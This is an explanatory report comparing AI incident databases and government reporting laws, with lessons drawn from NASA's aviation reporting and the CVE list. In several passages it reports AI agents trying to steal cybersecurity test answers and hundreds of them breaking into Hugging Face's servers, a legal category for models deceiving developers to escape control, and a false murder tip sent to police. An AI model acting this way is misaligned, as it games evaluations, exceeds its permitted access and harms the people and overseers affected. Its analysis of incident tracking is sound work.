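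The OECD's monitor has no human editor at this stage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software adds entries every day in five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on those that mention AI.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant.
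3. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents or hazards. It then labels each article separately, and the most common label wins.
4. A third OpenAI model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm.
5. The software compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that describe the same event.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
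|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm, plus "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm |
| Source of entries | Public documents that anyone can submit | News articles that software collects |
| Who writes and edits entries | Human editors | AI models, following the OECD's definitions |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026 |
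| Who pays | Donors and grants, with a search for corporate sponsors | The OECD, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |

The monitor grew by about 2,600 entries between mid-September and early December, or roughly 33 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, fewer than two a day.

Much of this gap comes from the hazards. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a bank executive's warning about job losses, an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin, and the US Air Force's plans to buy combat drones. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep forecasts and speculation out of the incident records. Quoting the OECD's total as a count of harms would therefore greatly overstate the number.

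### One cyberattack under two sets of rules

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can be used to compare the two methods. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test the company had given them. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

The OECD has an entry dated 4 September, weeks after the attack. Its title combines the security breach with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The summary also mentions the agents' misuse of a public wiki. The explanation of why this is an "incident" concerns the agents' posts on outside websites and leaves out the break-in. The details list the type of harm and the industry but have no separate line for the company that ran the agents.

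The OECD's monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Coverage of a long investigation can therefore appear as several incidents.

Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor's record of the attack would give the date it happened and list OpenAI as developer and deployer and Hugging Face as the harmed party. Later articles and official findings about the attack would go in the same record, but the lawsuit would go in a different one. An editor could also link the wiki episode to the attack's record as a related incident.

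An investigator would find the second kind of record far more useful, but it takes longer to produce. The OECD's software normally processes an event within four days. Atherton (2026) had to hold several agent incidents from late July for the next edition of *AI Incident Roundup* because editors had not processed them by the cutoff.

### How often an entry leads to a model or a deployer

The AI Incident Database has a field for the alleged deployer, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds such core fields filled in nearly all records. But a filled field may not identify anyone. When scammers used a deepfake of Guernsey's chief minister to promote a false investment, the deployer was an unknown group of scammers. The database lists that case on a page for incidents involving unidentified generative AI tools. Most scams that editors added between May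 and July 2026 have titles that mention a deepfake or cloned voice but no product.

The guide tells editors to enter a general class, such as "generative AI developers", when they don't know the company. This makes similar cases easier to find, but also makes the records look more complete than they are. A product's name doesn't identify which model was running either.

Records about agents have larger gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collected 487 records from public disclosures. None established which tools the agent could use, and the sources for 390 of them (80%) did not include what had happened to the controls meant to stop the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that investigators need the agent's activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools to find the cause of an incident, and that public databases have none of these.

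If a newspaper had covered the false bookings in Lisbon, an incident database entry could have helped a hotel in Porto recognise the same trick. The entry would not have led anyone to the operator unless it included the agent's identifier, which the booking site would have had to disclose.

### What the press covers

A database built on news also reflects what journalists notice and what editors have time to read. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven people or groups had submitted more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that most incidents involved systems from American companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that almost all the sources are in English. The number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to its importance. One frequent submitter said they stopped looking for articles when new ones had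 nothing to add or when they ran out of time.

A single editor can change how much of a country's AI harm a database records. After reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added that summer came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat this as a measure of how often harm occurs there, but the search suggests how much the database misses in countries where nobody has looked.

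*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. It warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any other company in the sample except Alphabet. That may reflect its conduct, its huge number of users or the press attention it gets, and the count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

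The same difficulty affects trends. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars in the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). They have become safer per mile, but companies are putting more of them on the road, so the number of crashes could rise even as the technology improves. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the databases' counts as a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, and the counts can't support much more than that.

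### Compulsory reports to governments

Officials can demand logs and technical details that journalists can't get. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some companies to report incidents, and according to the American Enterprise Institute, Illinois has too.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The national regulator where the incident happened, which tells the Commission | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No public list, and officials must protect confidential information |
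| EU AI Act, most powerful models | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The same confidentiality rules apply |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | The governor, legislature and other agencies may receive it, but the public cannot request it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The Act creates no public list of incidents |

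The EU's incident-reporting rule for high-risk AI systems will have little effect before the AI Act's postponed duties start in December 2027. The rule for powerful models has applied since August 2025. Its deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice specifies 2 to 15 days for first reports, depending on the harm.

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An ordinary report needs only four items, according to the text of the law on CounselStack: the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's in-house use of a model. Morrison Foerster lists the same four for New York. Neither list includes logs or the model's version, which investigators need most, so officials would have to ask for them.

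California has not published figures for the reports it receives. Its first summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised and will combine all the incidents. Even the reports passed to legislators may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). New York has not started collecting reports, and published figures for the EU are hard to find.

California's incident-reporting law has already proved too narrow in one case. In August 2026 Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents broke into the company's servers, "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho. The law covers four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer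 to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack fit none of the four, and a false murder tip like the one Claude sent to the Philadelphia police almost certainly would not either.

The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards in November. A lower reporting threshold would be one of the most useful changes, because near-disasters offer lessons without the harm of an actual disaster.

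### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation had to solve the problem of near misses in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

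The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA an account with their name and telephone number on a separate strip. NASA's analysts can call with questions before they return the strip to the pilot. They remove identifying details from the account before it enters a public database. If an account reveals an urgent danger, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

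Reporting a mistake also gives the pilot some protection. If the FAA learns of it another way, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

NASA has received more than two million reports, and it says it has never revealed who sent one. The total shows that many people will report their own errors when the recipient can't punish them, but it doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because pilots choose whether to report.

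Anonymous incident reporting would be harder in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides who wrote it. But only a few companies train the most powerful models, and a detailed account of an escaped agent could immediately identify one of them. Employees might be better placed to report than companies, as individual pilots are in aviation, but they would need protection from both their employers and the state.

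AI companies also fear lawsuits at least as much as they fear regulators. McGregor points out that a claimant's lawyer would want an honest internal account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This might make products safer, but it could also leave injured people without the evidence they need. A fairer arrangement would protect reports of near misses, as NASA's system does, and leave injuries to the courts.

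### The list of software flaws that nearly lost its funder

Security engineers have shared a common list of software flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), since 1999. The list gives each known flaw a number, so that a software maker, a bank and a government can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Hundreds of approved companies and other organisations assign numbers, but all rely on the same central programme.

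A letter from MITRE to the CVE programme's board, made public on 15 April 2025, warned that the government's funding would run out the next day. Existing records would have survived, but new flaws might have gone without the common numbers that security tools around the world depend on. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

Three alternatives appeared within weeks:

- Several board members announced a CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to take over the programme and end its dependence on one government.
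- The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own European Vulnerability Database in May. It had been preparing this before the crisis, because an EU law required it.
- A computer emergency centre in Luxembourg started GCVE, in which independent organisations can issue numbers without a central authority.

CISA objected to private ownership, arguing in September 2025 that the list should remain a public good and that a privately run programme would face conflicts of interest. The CVE programme continued past the 11-month extension, and in June 2026 McGregor still cited it as a model of how governments can coordinate security data. The rival lists have not replaced it. The European database assigns its own numbers to flaws but shows the CVE numbers beside them, which limits confusion.

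CVE's non-profit operator offered little protection against a loss of funding, because one customer paid for everything. NASA's reporting system has the same weakness, since the FAA funds it. An emergency extension deals with a missed payment, while having several funders would make a missed payment less likely to matter. Spare copies and cross-references let users carry on if the operator stops.

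### Money and influence

The AI Incident Database is more fragile than CVE was. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and hosting costs that jumped in December 2025. In November, users had downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 complete copies of the database. Open Philanthropy once recommended a $100,000 grant, but McGregor doubts that foundations are suited to paying for routine maintenance.

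The non-profit is therefore running a one-year trial, led by the firm Trustible, to find sponsors among companies that sell AI safety and compliance services. Sponsors get early access to data and direct input into how the database develops. These companies have a commercial interest in the database because a long list of incidents helps them sell their services. McGregor found that a Google search for the database's address returned a first page full of their advertisements. Nothing suggests that a sponsor has influenced an entry, and the published editing rules would make that easier to spot. Sponsors should still have no say over what counts as an incident.

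Anyone can download the whole AI Incident Database, so the records could survive if the non-profit that runs it closed. This is the database's best protection, though someone would need to find new editors.

The OECD has steadier funding but depends on outside suppliers. It gets its articles from one news service and uses OpenAI's models to decide which events count, including events that involve OpenAI. There is no evidence that this has biased the results. Adding a second company's model, or having people check a sample of entries, would make bias easier to rule out.

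### Who should receive which reports

A regulator is the natural recipient for reports of serious harm, because it can demand evidence and punish a company that hides it. But that power discourages people from volunteering their mistakes, and California's example shows how little the public may learn. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. This fits the evidence better than having one organization hold all the reports.

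Reports of near misses should go to a neutral public body that cannot fine anyone. In the United States, the standards agency NIST might suit this role, because it is not a regulator and held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. A non-profit can keep the open record, because it can publish an allegation against a company or a government without their permission. It will miss incidents that never become public, so it needs the other two bodies to release at least the date, the product and the type of harm.

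McGregor proposes that governments start with security incidents, where companies already share information and the politics are easier. That is realistic, but it would delay tracking many of the harms that people report, such as wrongful arrests and dangerous advice from chatbots. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and begin with voluntary reporting. Companies have some reason to support such plans. McGregor told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that without good government statistics, the public will blame careful companies for the harm done by careless ones.

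Organisations that keep separate incident databases would need a shared number for each incident, as CVE provides for security flaws. In a talk, McGregor counted about seven organisations that track AI incidents and some 23 that handle incident reports more generally. To combine the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor, a researcher now has to match events by reading the entries.

### What the databases have changed

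The AI Incident Database has so far had its clearest influence on standards. McGregor reports that it helped form the basis for the OECD's common format for reporting incidents, which led to work at ETSI and ISO, two international standards bodies. *The Guardian* has also used the database's analysis in its reporting on deepfake fraud.

It is much harder to find a documented case of a company changing a product, or a legislature changing a law, because of a particular entry. The AI Incident Database records responses such as recalls, fines and corrected court filings, but these usually result from the event itself or from the news coverage that the entry is based on. NASA's analysts can send an urgent warning to whoever can remove a hazard. Neither AI database has an equivalent arrangement with the companies whose systems it lists.
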